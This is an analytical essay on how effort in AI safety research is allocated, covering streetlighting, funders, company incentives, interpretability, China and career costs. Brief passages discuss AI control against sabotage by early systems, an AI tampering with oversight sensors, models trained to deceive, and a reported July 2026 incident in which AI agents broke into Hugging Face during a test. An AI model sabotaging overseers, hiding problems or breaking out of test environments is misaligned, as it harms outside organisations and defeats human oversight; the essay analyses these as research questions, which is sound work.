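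Cost-effectiveness already includes a task's benefit, so a high cost-effectiveness ranking doesn't simply mean that the task is easy. The measure is closer to the product in the three-problem example than to tractability, and multiplying it by importance would count importance twice.

The two studies had similar results for some of the hard problems. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it is running, ranks fourth for importance in the 2026 agenda. In the 2025 survey it scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. The similarity is some evidence for these results because the studies used different methods, though some experts may have taken part in both.

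Some of the people behind the agenda could profit from it. Three of them, including both co-founders, work at Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this financial interest, and the research organisation RAND had reviewers without one look for signs of bias. Even without bias, people who know how to test AI systems are likely to judge testing to be tractable.

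### Whether alignment research drifts towards easy problems

Wentworth thinks alignment research has already succumbed to the streetlight effect. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A few hard problems stand between humanity and survival, and most alignment researchers are working on something else.
2. Everyone can see progress on an easy problem, but it is very hard to measure whether that progress makes humanity more likely to survive.
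3. Researchers carry on, and funders keep paying, where they can see progress.
4. Newcomers who do reach a hard problem often see no way to start and turn back to easier ones.
5. So the field fills up with work on easy problems, whether or not this work is valuable.

He illustrates the third step with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide who is right. Bob gets some small results, so he stays and his funding continues. After many such cases, the field contains mostly people like Bob, even if nobody has behaved dishonestly.

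For the fourth step he imagines Carol, who also tries to elicit latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nothing they measured would reveal the problem. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without depending on the sensors, can't see how to start, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she may say that her work is a useful step, or that future AI systems will handle the hard part.

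Wentworth takes the first step as given in this essay and links to essays that defend it. He also admits that the selection of Bobs over Alices would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The other steps therefore explain how a field could neglect the most important problems, but they don't show that AI safety has. He needs the first step to show that, and most of the serious objections are to the first step.

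#### Replies about tractability

A reviewer of the essay wrote a year later that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just researchers correctly prioritising more tractable problems. If so, work in alignment would be divided as it should be in the three-problem example, where most of the work goes to something other than the gravest problem. The reviewer accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a real problem and that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

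Wentworth could reply that his critics underestimate how tractable the hard problems are. He says physicists can often find an approach where other newcomers can't, because they know a lot of applied mathematics and can borrow tools from it. If he is right, problem A might have a tractability of 0.3 for a physicist and ought to get far more work than it does. His evidence is mostly personal experience, including a theory conference he admired. One of the conference's organisers replied to the essay with a sarcastic letter accusing him of dismissing work he hadn't followed closely.

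He also blames recruitment through university clubs, which he says bring in fairly ordinary science undergraduates. Someone with figures for MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, countered that only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so rounds had been undergraduates, and that about half of those accepted tended to be working professionals. These figures weaken his account of where researchers come from, but they don't show which problems those researchers choose.

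#### Replies about which problems are hard

In the discussion below *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader pointed out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. If most people's picture of the problem is wrong, those who refuse to be distracted may spend years on something irrelevant. The reader guessed that such stubbornness had historically done as much damage as streetlighting.

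Another reader took almost the opposite view to Wentworth's. He thought that theoretical work on how ideal agents reason was "a castle in the clouds", and that the field's worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real models. Others defended the theory, arguing, for example, that assuming unlimited computing power is a standard simplification in mathematics and machine learning and doesn't make a result useless.

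The argument over experiments is partly about feedback. A researcher who tests an idea on a real model may learn within a week that it is wrong, while an error in a theory about future superintelligence may go unnoticed for a decade. But that feedback is about today's models. If superintelligence turned out to be very different, researchers could keep getting better at controlling today's models without getting closer to controlling superintelligence.

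One reader mentioned that Darwin and Einstein each went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another agreed that alignment might need people like that, but saw no good way to decide whom to fund, since it is hard to tell a future Einstein from someone who is stuck. Readers also suggested that people who get nowhere should publish exactly why, so that the next person could avoid their mistakes or see something they had missed.

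#### The comparison with language models

One reader objected by comparing alignment with research on making AI more capable. Many specialists in language and vision had dismissed neural networks as superficial pattern-matching that made no progress on real intelligence, and they were largely wrong. Work that looks too shallow to lead anywhere can therefore be the start of a solution, and most of the work may be poor even in a healthy field.

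Wentworth replied that he minded the poor work less than its success in attracting attention and imitators. He proposed asking whether a result is general enough to remain useful once the rest of the problem is solved, possibly in ways nobody expects. The reader answered that capability research hadn't rewarded the right ideas either. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The 2020 paper showing how performance improves with scale attracted almost no attention at first.

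This comparison shows that experts can misjudge which research is superficial, but it leaves out the simple methods that failed. Capability researchers also had decades to correct their mistakes. People who expect superintelligence soon think alignment researchers have much less time to find out which of their methods work.

#### What could count against the charge

Readers also disagreed about whether people avoid hard problems as Carol does. One said researchers gain respect for pointing out new difficulties, so they have a reason to do it. Another, who had met between 100 and 200 people working on AI safety in about two years, thought the vast majority were doing work that was comfortable and easy to explain, but neither reader had made a systematic count.

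Wentworth makes his diagnosis hard to test by claiming that someone who is flinching will always find a rationalisation, and will find another if you argue them out of the first. This may be true of some people, but it means that nothing Carol says in her defence can count as evidence for her. It would be more useful to ask researchers in advance what would make them stop. One of those who replied said he would drop work on eliciting latent knowledge and on debate if he were confident that the theoretical objections ruled out even imperfect, improvised versions.

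### When the easier work is capability research

Alignment researchers may also move towards making AI more capable because that work is easier. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI from 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that this happened at the leading companies over the past decade. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers who cared about alignment developed it, partly as a step towards supervising stronger systems, but it also made a better product. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

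Ngo thinks people persuaded themselves that such work was good for safety because they wanted influence and prestige, or to feel that they were doing something important. Christiano, who helped develop the method, doesn't think it was very important to ChatGPT's success. Someone replying to an earlier post in Ngo's series gives a simpler explanation, which is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak. If so, they add, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake, because there may have been no practical way to get much more alignment for each advance in capabilities.

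Both explanations could be partly right. Someone who wants to reduce the danger and see results will be tempted by a project that seems likely to improve safety a little and make the model much better.

### AI control and the likelier routes to catastrophe

Safety researchers also disagree about whether AI control deserves as much effort as it gets. Wentworth followed his essay with *The Case Against AI Control Research* in January 2025. He accepted that control might stop an early, roughly human-level system from deliberately working against its makers. But he thought most of the danger was that people would ask such a system how to align its much more powerful successors, get an answer that looks good but is wrong, and build the successors anyway. This could happen even if the early system wasn't plotting anything.

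Supporters of control think deliberate sabotage by early systems is likely enough to deserve a serious defence. They also hope control will let people get a lot of safety research from those systems before anyone knows whether to trust them. O'Brien and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and staff of the UK AI Security Institute have endorsed the approach.

Someone who agreed with Wentworth that mistaken research is the likelier route to disaster could still sensibly work on control. Suppose a quarter of the danger comes from sabotage by early systems and three-quarters from mistaken research that people trust. If a team working on control could halve the danger from sabotage, it would remove 12.5% of the total. If the same team could reduce the danger from mistaken research by only a tenth, working on that would remove 7.5%. The real figures could favour either choice, and there is very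 little evidence about them.

The 2025 survey slightly supports both sides. Control mechanisms for untrusted models had the lowest importance score of the 15 most promising areas, at 4.00, but one of the highest tractability scores, at 4.25. This is the pattern Wentworth complains about. Still, a 4 means that the raters (only four people) agreed on average that solving the problem would significantly reduce severe harm.

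### Interpretability as a test case

Interpretability is the largest subject in the three-conference count of safety papers, so it matters whether people study it because it is important or because it is enjoyable and produces results. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls mechanistic interpretability probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. It appeals to researchers because it offers a possible way to catch models lying, suits people who like to take things apart, and often lets a student find something new in a small model within weeks.

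By 2023 some safety researchers thought interpretability had become too popular. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the proposed ways interpretability could prevent a catastrophe and argued that hardly any were convincing. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing it over other technical work. He later replied to Wentworth that this was the same kind of failure Wentworth had described, and that it applied to some extent across the field, but he doubted that recruiting physicists would help.

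Wentworth is less critical of interpretability. In the same discussion, he said that about 90% of it was worthless, usually because of streetlighting, but that the field didn't seem too bad at rewarding the right work. He thought it could plausibly be on track to solve the core problems of alignment if humanity had about ten times as much time as he expected. So two people who believe that safety research drifts towards easy problems disagree about whether interpretability, its largest subject, is a good example.

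In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool meant to break down a model's internal activity into pieces that people can understand. The team had tested whether it could help detect harmful intentions in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the training data, and a much simpler classifier did better. The team decided to work less on sparse autoencoders, and towards the end of the year it described a broader change. It would choose problems for their relevance to safety and check its progress on tasks with measurable results, rather than aiming mainly to reverse-engineer models as completely as possible.

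This counts against the idea that interpretability researchers simply work on whatever is easiest to study. The team was expert in a popular tool and could have gone on publishing about it for years. Instead, it tested whether the tool was useful for something else, reported that it wasn't, and changed direction. But one team's behaviour is weak evidence about a field with hundreds of papers, and a critic might say that researchers who choose measurable tasks are still choosing what is easy to study. It is much easier to measure how well a tool detects harmful requests than whether a future system is hiding its aims.

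Specialists were still fairly hopeful about interpretability in early 2025. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, testing and applying interpretability methods scored 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability, with seven or eight raters. Understanding how language models reason scored higher for importance and lower for tractability. The shift at Google DeepMind fits these ratings reasonably well, since it moved people from the more ambitious goal to the more achievable one. Interpretability has also remained popular, but the published counts don't show how many of the papers test their methods on something that matters for safety, so we can't tell from them whether this is streetlighting.

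### When AI systems do the research

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo as listing attempts to build automated alignment researchers among the field's current mistakes, because he thinks the work is very similar to making AI as capable as possible. Many safety researchers, by contrast, hope that AI systems will soon do much of the work on alignment.

Even if he is wrong, automation may favour problems where progress is easy to measure, because an AI system that learns by trial and error needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In late 2024, a participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay predicted that OpenAI's new reasoning methods would work well on problems where answers are easy to check and training data is easy to get, and poorly elsewhere. Some alignment problems fit this description. For example, an automated researcher could try thousands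 of ways to detect harmful requests and keep the one that made the fewest errors. Nobody has a comparable way to test an argument that a superintelligent system would remain safe.

This needn't be bad for the harder problems if people respond sensibly. Suppose 100 researchers divide their time properly among the three problems in the example, with 25 on A, 50 on B and 25 on C. AI systems then arrive that can do the work of 300 people on B and C but are useless on A. The proper shares haven't changed, so of the total work of 400 people, A should now get 100, B 200 and C 100. The AI systems can do all the work on B and C, so all 100 people should move to A.

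A researcher who supervised AI systems working on B would make more visible progress in a month than she used to in a year, while her colleagues on A would still have none. If Wentworth is right about how researchers and funders respond to progress, AI systems might well draw people away from A just when they were most needed there. Companies may solve many of the easily measured problems anyway, because they can see the failures and customers complain about them.

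AI systems could still help with A if people find it easier to recognise a good solution than to invent one. This is often true in mathematics, where checking a proof can take far less time than finding it. It may not be true of alignment, where experienced theorists disagree about which problems are hard. On a problem like that, human judges could fully approve a solution that was convincing but wrong.

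## How funders, employers and careers direct research

A researcher who has found an important and solvable problem still needs a salary, computing power and often a supervisor. Whoever provides these can change what she works on, even if her view of the risk stays the same. A grantmaker may turn down a good proposal because nobody on its staff has time to assess it. A company may prefer safety work that also improves its product, and a student may study whatever the only available supervisor studies.

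### Philanthropic money

A donor influences research mainly by choosing whom to pay. Applicants who are turned down can try another donor, but AI safety has few. In the three-conference count of safety papers, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was credited in 120 papers. The next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, had 10, and the Future of Life Institute had eight.

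Coefficient Giving therefore dominates philanthropic support for these papers, but 120 papers is only about 5% of the 2,328 safety papers counted. The real figure is probably higher, because money can also reach authors indirectly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that a small circle of donors with ties to the effective altruism movement pays for training programmes such as MATS, and a student in one of them might thank the programme but not its donors. Still, only about 600 of the safety papers have a visible link to any safety organisation or funder on the team's list. One donor could therefore greatly influence the AI safety community while having very little influence over most safety papers.

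Since January 2024 Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the same source. Such totals don't measure how worried the funder is. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organisation's own capacity had limited its grantmaking for a year or two, partly because it struggled to hire people with the technical knowledge to assess proposals. His team also looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

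A funder with nobody to read more proposals might hardly change its spending even if it decided that the danger was twice as great as it had thought. If it then hired five grantmakers, its spending might double in a year when nobody's opinion changed.

Funding may soon change a great deal for a reason even less related to the danger. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. It expects the total to pass $1 billion by next year, after Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public and their employees become rich. The increase will depend partly on the share price, so safety research could receive more money if investors became more excited about AI products, even without new evidence about the risks.

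Some people worry that this money will go to only a few organisations. In *The Flood*, Leicht makes this argument about political spending. He says a handful of safety groups in Washington mostly share the same tactics, and he fears that new donors will either give these groups more than they can use well or give nothing. His example is a draft law that would have strengthened federal oversight of the most advanced AI but overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups campaigned against it. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks a politician who cared about safety but accepted that trade-off would have found hardly any organised support.

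Research could have the same problem. A newly rich engineer with no time to compare 50 proposals will probably give to a programme she has heard of, so subjects that are already popular would get most of the new money. But donors have more places to fund research than to fund Washington advocacy, including universities in dozens of countries, and Leicht's argument doesn't show that donors will overlook them.

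### Concern without jobs in China

Worry about AI can lead to a well-paid career in San Francisco or London, but China has few paid jobs for people who want to work on the problem. A ChinaTalk writer who used to live in Beijing met many talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. The only openings were some poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of other posts, and their families and friends expected them to get an ordinary job eventually.

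The shortage of money is partly a result of Chinese law. The 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and encourages gifts to causes the state already approves of, such as schools and hospitals. Another law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits received 80–90% of their funding from abroad before this law and 80–90% from inside China in the years after it. Chinese charities took in about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. One or two of China's more than 500 billionaires could finance a whole field of safety research, but none has done so.

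Most of the work therefore happens in state-backed institutions with many other duties. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about one in ten papers in a database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, but it also builds its own language models. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes began in February 2025 as a network of people who already had jobs elsewhere. ChinaTalk argues that small independent organisations can pursue ideas before any government considers them important, which is much harder inside a state institution.

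Semafor reported that safety made up 1% of Chinese AI papers and 5% of American ones from 2017 to 2021. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese researchers were less worried. But the lack of safety charities in China can't easily explain all of it, because most Western safety papers now have no visible link to a safety charity either, and a Chinese professor with an ordinary grant could write similar ones. ChinaTalk's evidence about people's opinions also comes largely from conversations with those who were already interested, so it shows that concern can exist without much research, but not how common the concern is.

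### What companies pay for

Published estimates suggest that AI companies employ few people to work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared the investment in these jobs to a rounding error. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

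Mentat objects that the count has no clear definition of safety work. It combines a team of two or three people at xAI with about 200 at OpenAI, though the two groups may do very different work. A full-time count also leaves out an engineer who spends a third of her week monitoring models for misuse. The total of 11,000 presumably includes people in sales, law and accounting, so safety's share of the research staff would be larger than 3.4%.

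Even after a generous correction, the share of staff working on safety would probably be well below 16%, the share of companies' generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues found were about safety. The two figures cover different companies and years, but the gap fits the suspicion that publications overstate how much of the companies' work is about safety.

#### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

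In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

The promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured "so far" in 2023, which would be just 2% of the total if the company's computing power later grew tenfold. OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. It disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with the team told reporters that it never received the promised share. Fortune (2024) reported in August on an exodus of researchers who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that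 can do most economically valuable work.

The promise in 2023 and the closure in 2024 could have led an observer to opposite conclusions about how seriously OpenAI took the risk, and neither is a reliable measure. Sutskever and Leike may have believed everything in the announcement, but they had to compete with product teams for computing power, and the outcome depended on people who may have disagreed with them.

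#### Which safety research suits a company

Companies also have stronger reasons to do some kinds of safety research than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm. It sorts the papers by subject and considers whether work on each subject would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

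| Research area | Papers | Main reasons for or against, in the view of Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff; may help with laws on explaining decisions |
| Robustness | 10 | Opens up markets where failures are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators and supports claims that a model is safe |
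| Power-seeking | 3 | Little benefit yet; limits on models could make them less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Distant benefits; the resulting systems may be less capable |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could alarm the public and create legal liability |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Useful for products, but it is hard to say who is to blame for failures |
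| AI control | 0 | Little publicity value; could allow the use of models nobody fully trusts |

The largest category fits this explanation well. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a company would have good commercial reasons to work on even if its managers thought an AI takeover was impossible.

Companies have reasons to avoid some safety research, such as work on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. If a company trains a model to deceive people, journalists may report that it has built a deceptive AI. If one of its products later deceives a customer, the experiment could help prove in court that the company knew about the danger. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, safety by design and the safety of interacting systems unless governments, charities or universities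 supported research on these subjects.

But Anthropic's researchers pioneered the study of model organisms despite these disadvantages, and Anthropic also wrote most of the companies' interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's history and values may explain the interest in interpretability better than commercial incentives do. They left the values of staff and managers out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of subject. Commercial incentives also don't easily explain why the companies published only three papers on honesty, since a chatbot that never made things up would be extremely valuable. The companies may have kept other work on honesty secret because it was valuable.

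Delaney and colleagues also judged the incentives themselves, and they already knew how many papers each subject had. It is easy to explain why a company would do what it has already done, so the match between incentives and papers is suggestive at best. They made a few predictions that are easier to test, including that companies would do more research on AI control if outsiders showed it was promising. Google DeepMind has since endorsed the approach.

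#### What companies let their researchers publish

Employers can also influence what researchers study by controlling publication. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that their comments were mostly about how the work would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to begin, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company may not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

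If that is typical, companies' publications contain less about danger than their researchers would choose to write. Transformer also accuses companies of the opposite, "safety-washing", in which leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic and then present their own firm as the one that can build it responsibly. A company could easily do both, because a detailed paper about a fault in its current product could drive away customers in a way that a general warning about future AI would not.

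A reputation for safety can also help a company hire. Lazzaro (2024) reported that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract AI researchers. So a company could have good reason to pay for visible safety research even if the people it hired as a result worked on making its models more capable.

#### After the incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

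The companies changed their plans within weeks. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused some of its riskier training. OpenAI paused part of its own training for two weeks. The 150 engineers equal about 40% of the number of people Olson had counted as working on safety at all four companies in March. Most of them may be doing work that she wouldn't have counted, but the move shows how quickly a company can reassign staff when its managers want to.

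The incidents could have changed the managers' beliefs. A manager who had been confident that agents would stay inside a test environment had just learned otherwise, and could reasonably have put more people on security without any outside pressure. But there was outside pressure too, because a company whose software breaks into other firms has to answer to the victims, to customers who trust it with their data, and to politicians who may want to regulate it.

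The 150 engineers' new work fits outside pressure slightly better than it fits a growing fear among managers of losing control of future systems. Customers care about reliability and privacy whether or not AI threatens humanity, and privacy has little to do with agents escaping from a test. If that fear had been the main reason, managers might have moved more people to alignment or AI control. But product engineers can probably learn security work faster than alignment research, and good security would also make it harder for a dangerous model to escape. The move is therefore consistent with both explanations. The number of engineers still in their new jobs after a year without an incident would be better evidence.

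The attack on Hugging Face may also change the incentives that Delaney and colleagues described. They thought companies had little reason to study failures among several AI systems because it would be hard to say whose fault a failure was. All the agents in this attack belonged to OpenAI, so there was little doubt about whose fault it was. That gives companies a better reason to study large groups of their own agents, but not necessarily how those agents interact with a competitor's.

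### Public budgets

Governments can pay for research that companies have little reason to do, but their spending varies widely. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models, received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year.

At recent exchange rates, the British institute has roughly nine times as much money as its American counterpart, although the American economy is far larger and most of the leading AI companies are American. Officials in both countries can read the same research, and a catastrophe caused by AI would probably affect both. The two budgets therefore can't both be a good measure of how severe each government should think the risk is. They depend on other things, such as how much each government wants to regulate its own companies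 and which minister happened to support the idea.

Public money can change which subjects get studied. The three companies published only two papers on safety by design, a category that includes attempts to build AI systems with a mathematical proof that their risk is below some limit. But Delaney and colleagues note that a British government research agency committed £59 million to this kind of work. They also think governments should pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, even though companies already develop such tests, because a company has an interest in writing tests that its own models will pass.

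According to Transformer, US government research agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so most independent safety organisations turn to private donors. Low public funding therefore limits the amount of research and makes the field more dependent on the few philanthropists willing to fund it.

### Training and supervisors

Newcomers have the most freedom to choose a subject, but they usually choose from what their supervisors offer. MATS, a training programme, pairs people at the start of their careers with experienced mentors. In the three-conference count, it led more safety papers (48) than any other organisation, ahead of the Canadian institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The method favours MATS a little, because a training programme counts as the leading organisation even if a paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. Google DeepMind had at least one author on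 107 safety papers, including those led by other organisations. Even so, MATS has clearly become one of the main sources of safety papers, and its choice of mentors helps to decide what the next group of researchers will study.

Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer, and a place is now almost as hard to get as one at Harvard. Some applicants are surely frightened by what AI might do. Others may want a respected qualification in a growing field that pays well. Many will have both reasons, and an application doesn't necessarily show an applicant's motives.

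Funders, employers and career incentives may partly explain why interpretability is popular. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained it more light-heartedly in 2024, writing that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". Delaney and colleagues add that the subject suits universities, which often can't access the largest models.

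These explanations are compatible, and none of them shows that interpretability is a bad choice. A grantmaker who thinks interpretability is the best way to catch a deceptive model should encourage students to study it. But if a student joined the field because her adviser had a grant, her choice is not extra evidence that the grantmaker was right.

Publishing habits can reinforce these choices. Many members of the AI safety community post their results on forums such as LessWrong because even a fast conference takes about three months, which feels very long to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they don't publish at the usual conferences, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. A newcomer who needs this group's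 approval to get a job has a good reason to write about what already interests the group.

### How much it costs to change a scientist's subject

People who already have a specialism are much harder to redirect. The best measurements come from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for research on particular topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse. Each competition typically had $2–3 million to award.

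Myers examined how scientists' decisions to apply for grants depended on the money available and on how similar each competition's topic was to their earlier work. Applying for an unfamiliar topic means learning new methods and perhaps buying new equipment, so scientists who apply anyway must think the possible grant is worth the trouble. From many such decisions, he could estimate how much money it takes to make up for a given change of topic.

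In an article about the study for the London School of Economics, Myers (2019) estimated that scientists would want about $4 million to change their work by 30%, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the summary of an earlier version of the study, which puts the cost of a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding.

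Scientists paid much more attention to whether a topic was familiar than to how much money was on offer. In the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect on the chance of applying is about 100 times larger for scientists whose work is in the top 1% for similarity to the topic than for those at the 80th percentile. A funder who offers money for a new subject will therefore get applications mostly from people already working on something very close to it.

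Winning a grant changed what scientists studied. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. In the published study, Myers adds that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

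If it takes $4 million to change one scientist's direction by 30%, the $205 million that Coefficient Giving has spent since January 2024 would do so for about 50 scientists. The price is probably lower in AI, because a machine-learning researcher can start work on a new question without building a laboratory. This may help explain why safety papers have multiplied so quickly at the conferences. However, many of the new authors may not have changed direction much. Someone who used to trick image classifiers can trick chatbots with similar methods and call the result AI safety. This would fit Myers's finding that researchers prefer subjects close to what they already know.

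If switching fields is difficult, the topics researchers work on today partly reflect what looked important, or got funding, when they were choosing their doctoral topics. Convincing evidence that AI control mattered twice as much as people had thought, or that some other danger was imaginary, might take years to change how much each is studied.

### Whether a small network decides what the field believes

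Some critics think a few connected people have decided what the whole field worries about. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace many of the field's ideas to two small organisations, Yudkowsky's MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Their members wrote most of the influential early articles, although only a minority had a background in technical AI research. They also helped shape the industry, as when Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff report that critics call the result a "near-monoculture".

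Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a more detailed version of this criticism in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that the community sustains itself through four connected activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums' career advice, takes a job building language models and reads the community's papers in her spare time. At every stage she hears from people with similar opinions, so she may give their agreement more weight than it deserves.

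The same donors also pay for people outside research. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes how Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. METR, whose evaluations of AI models many people rely on, has employed people from leading AI companies and from organisations close to Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these connections in good faith. But honest people can make the same mistake if they all learned the subject from one another. Transformer quotes a paper comparing research on scheming AI with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did.

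Supporters of the funders can reply to the critics that donors paid for AI safety work because they believed the risk was serious, rather than coming to believe it because they had paid for the work. Effective altruists compared many ways of doing good, including malaria nets and treatment for parasitic worms, and concluded that risks from AI deserved a lot of money. On this account, the grants are evidence about how serious the risk is, because they reflect a careful judgement backed with money that could have saved lives elsewhere.

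This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make each paper a separate piece of evidence. Suppose one donor studies the arguments, decides that a takeover by AI is a serious risk and pays 40 researchers to work on it. There may be only one independent judgement here, the donor's, plus whatever the researchers found out after they started, but someone who counts the researchers might think there are 40. If 40 donors with different backgrounds had each read the arguments and paid for one researcher, the number of researchers would be the same but the case for taking the risk seriously would be stronger.

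Grants also depend on how tractable and neglected a problem is and how much staff time the funder has. What grantmakers have written about the risk is therefore a better guide to how dangerous they think AI is than the total of their grants.

AI company employees should increase the number of donors, but they may add less independent judgement than that increase suggests. Many of them work for the same few companies, live in the same cities and read the same forums as earlier grantmakers. Their donations would also come from wealth created by the companies building the technology, so their opinion of the danger could be unusually well informed, unusually biased, or both.

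## Whether work on loss of control takes effort from other harms

Critics of AI safety research argue that worrying about a future catastrophe leaves fewer resources for harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ryan Calo, a law professor, replied in *Undark* that "money and attention are finite". A *Nature* editorial, which Huw Price quotes in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

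In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how work on existential risk could take effort from other harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only a few risks, and money spent on one problem isn't available for another. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up preoccupied with one danger. Richards and colleagues object to making extinction a global priority, but they don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they think some of it, such as detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, would help people now.

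Calo also suspects that talk of extinction suits AI companies. He thinks they could respond to it with vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost a pittance compared with repairing the damage AI already does. If he is right, work on loss of control could use very little money and still do harm by reducing the pressure on the companies.

Attention, money and researchers' time can each move without the others, and different evidence would show displacement in each case:

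- **Attention:** people who hear about extinction become less concerned about present harms than they would have been, or lawmakers do less about them.
- **Money:** a funder pays for work on loss of control with money that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.
- **Researchers' time:** people leave work on present harms for loss of control, or newcomers choose loss of control when they would otherwise have worked on present harms.

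A fall in the share of papers on other harms doesn't by itself show that work on loss of control has taken effort from them. If a field with 100 papers on discrimination and 10 on loss of control grows to 200 of each, discrimination's share falls from 91% to 50% although the amount of work on it has doubled. Even if effort had moved, that wouldn't prove anyone had made a mistake. People who think extinction is a serious risk will want some resources to move, even if those who think the risk is negligible object to losing any.

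### Public attention

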